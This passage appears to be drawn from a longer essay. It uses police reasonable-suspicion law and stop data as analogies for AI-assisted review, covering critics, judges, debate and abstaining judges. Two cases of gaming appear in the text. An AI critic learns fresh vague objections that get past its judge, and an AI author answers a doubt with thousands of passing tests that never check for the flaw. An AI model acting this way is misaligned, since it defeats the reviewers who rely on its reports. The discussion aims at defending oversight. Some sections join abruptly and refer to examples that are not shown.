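The Supreme Court's ruling in *District of Columbia v. R. W.* (2026) shows how a judge can fail to consider the evidence as a whole. At about two in the morning, police answered a call about a suspicious car. Two passengers ran away, and the driver began to reverse with a door still open. A lower court set aside the call and the passengers' flight, then decided that the late hour and the moving car didn't justify stopping the driver. The majority reversed because judges must weigh such facts together.

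Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that any readable opinion goes through the facts in turn and gives some of them no weight before adding up the rest. Her point is fair, and a judge can follow both principles by dropping only those of the twelve choices that do not affect the result.

Adding up facts can also exaggerate the evidence. The odds of one in 4,096 for the twelve choices hold only if they are independent. If a standard protocol written before the study fixed eight of them, the researchers made only four, and four choices line up by chance one time in 16. A critic who lists twelve facts should therefore say whether they have a common cause.

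The main complaint about the *Terry* standard is that officers can supply the facts after the stop. Lerner (2006), in *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches*, argues that an officer with a hunch will act on it and work out the reasons months later, before the hearing. This rewards officers who are good with words. He would rather judge officers by how often their stops find criminals, which is close to scoring a critic on its record.

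*Reasonable Suspicion and the Exclusionary Rule*, a reply on a law blog, explains why courts can't easily judge police hunches by their results. It points out that almost all the stops that reach a judge led to an arrest, because other stops rarely produce a case. A judge who looked at results would therefore conclude that hunches are nearly always right. Developers can avoid this problem by recording every concern their AI critic raises, not only the ones that prove correct.

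New York's police records show how stated reasons can turn into a routine. Officers ticked boxes on a form to explain each stop, and Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, analysed more than four million of these forms from 2004 to 2012. The average number of reasons per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8, and the share of stops with five or more rose from 16.5% to 29.5%. Fagan and Geller conclude that the officers' accounts had become scripts. Better training could explain some of the increase, but they think it more likely that officers were fitting what they saw to the boxes.

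Giving more reasons did not mean the reasons were good. In *Precinct or prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) used what was known before each search to estimate the chance that a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. According to an earlier summary by Goel (2015), the chance was less than 1% in 44% of these stops.

Some grounds for suspicion fit everybody. *The New Arizona Immigration Law Raises an Old Question* (Dorf, 2010) repeats a list of facts that courts had accepted as signs of drug smuggling, including both making and avoiding eye contact with an officer, and arriving early in the morning, in the afternoon and late at night. Banning such grounds one at a time may not work. *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* describes how, after sustained criticism of "furtive movements", police turned to "blading", a loosely defined way of standing or turning the body. Similarly,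 if a judge learns to ignore "insufficiently rigorous", an AI critic trained against that judge could find another vague phrase.

Developers can detect recycled objections by running the critic on work they know to be sound. If it cites the same grounds as often in sound work as in flawed work, those grounds don't help tell the two apart, however specific they are. Asking the critic for a test is a stronger defence, because it has to state in advance which result would prove it wrong. An objection that includes "If the effect remains when the excluded patients are added back, I withdraw this" is hard to reuse for every study.

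Suppose the critic in the example can give real grounds for 12 of its 18 correct concerns and 24 of its 90 false ones. Reviewing only those 36 concerns takes 72 hours and confirms eight flaws, at nine hours each. Reviewing the other 72 would confirm four more, at 36 hours each. Requiring grounds is therefore worthwhile only if catching a flaw is worth less than 36 hours of review. If the critic learns to write convincing grounds for every concern, reviewers will again have all 108 to check.

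Dorf accepts that officers might judge more accurately if they didn't have to explain themselves. He defends the requirement anyway, because hunches can reflect racial prejudice and fairness is worth some loss of accuracy. This argument is weaker when the author is an AI system, since a program has no comparable right to be left alone, but it is almost as strong for a scientist whose paper or job depends on the verdict.

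### Asking the author for more evidence

Sometimes the author can settle a concern with far less work than the critic or the judge could. If each of the twelve choices in a study had one reasonable alternative, there are 4,096 ways to run the analysis. The critic can't run any of them without the data, but the author may be able to run them all overnight and report how many support the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate goes further and rewards the author only for showing which of the critic's probabilities is wrong.

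This rule suits cases where the author controls the evidence, as AI companies do when outsiders review their safety claims. It also gives authors less reason to make their work hard to check, because they can expect a request for more evidence if they do.

The work of answering concerns falls mostly on authors who have done nothing wrong. If each answer takes four hours, authors spend 432 hours on the 108 concerns in the example, 360 of them defending sound analyses. Some authors whose work is sound have no further evidence to give, however long they spend. When the evidence doesn't arrive, the judge has to either reject the work, which lets a critic block anything that is hard to support, or accept it, which lets authors ignore every request.

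An AI judge can reduce the need for human review by looking for evidence first. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure about an answer searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict and refers the case to a person. The method uses labelled examples to set how much doubt makes the judge abstain, so that, with high probability, its error rate on the cases it decides stays below a chosen limit. People must still review the difficult cases, and the study doesn't include that review.

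An AI author can also abuse the rule by answering a vague doubt with thousands of passing tests that don't check for the flaw. Before the author starts work, the critic should therefore say what evidence would resolve its doubt. This partly restores the requirement that critics give grounds for their doubts.

The requirement that a concern be "credible" has to keep out critics who would use requests as a weapon. A judge could make critics stake something, such as part of their future allowance of requests, which they would lose whenever the author's evidence answers the concern. But a critic who is right one time in six will object only if it gains more than five times as much from a success as it loses from a failure. If the evidence exposes only 12 of the 18 flaws, the gain has to be more than eight times the loss. A stake large enough to stop a dishonest critic could easily silence this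 one, even though its concerns cut the time needed to find a flaw from 93 hours to 18.
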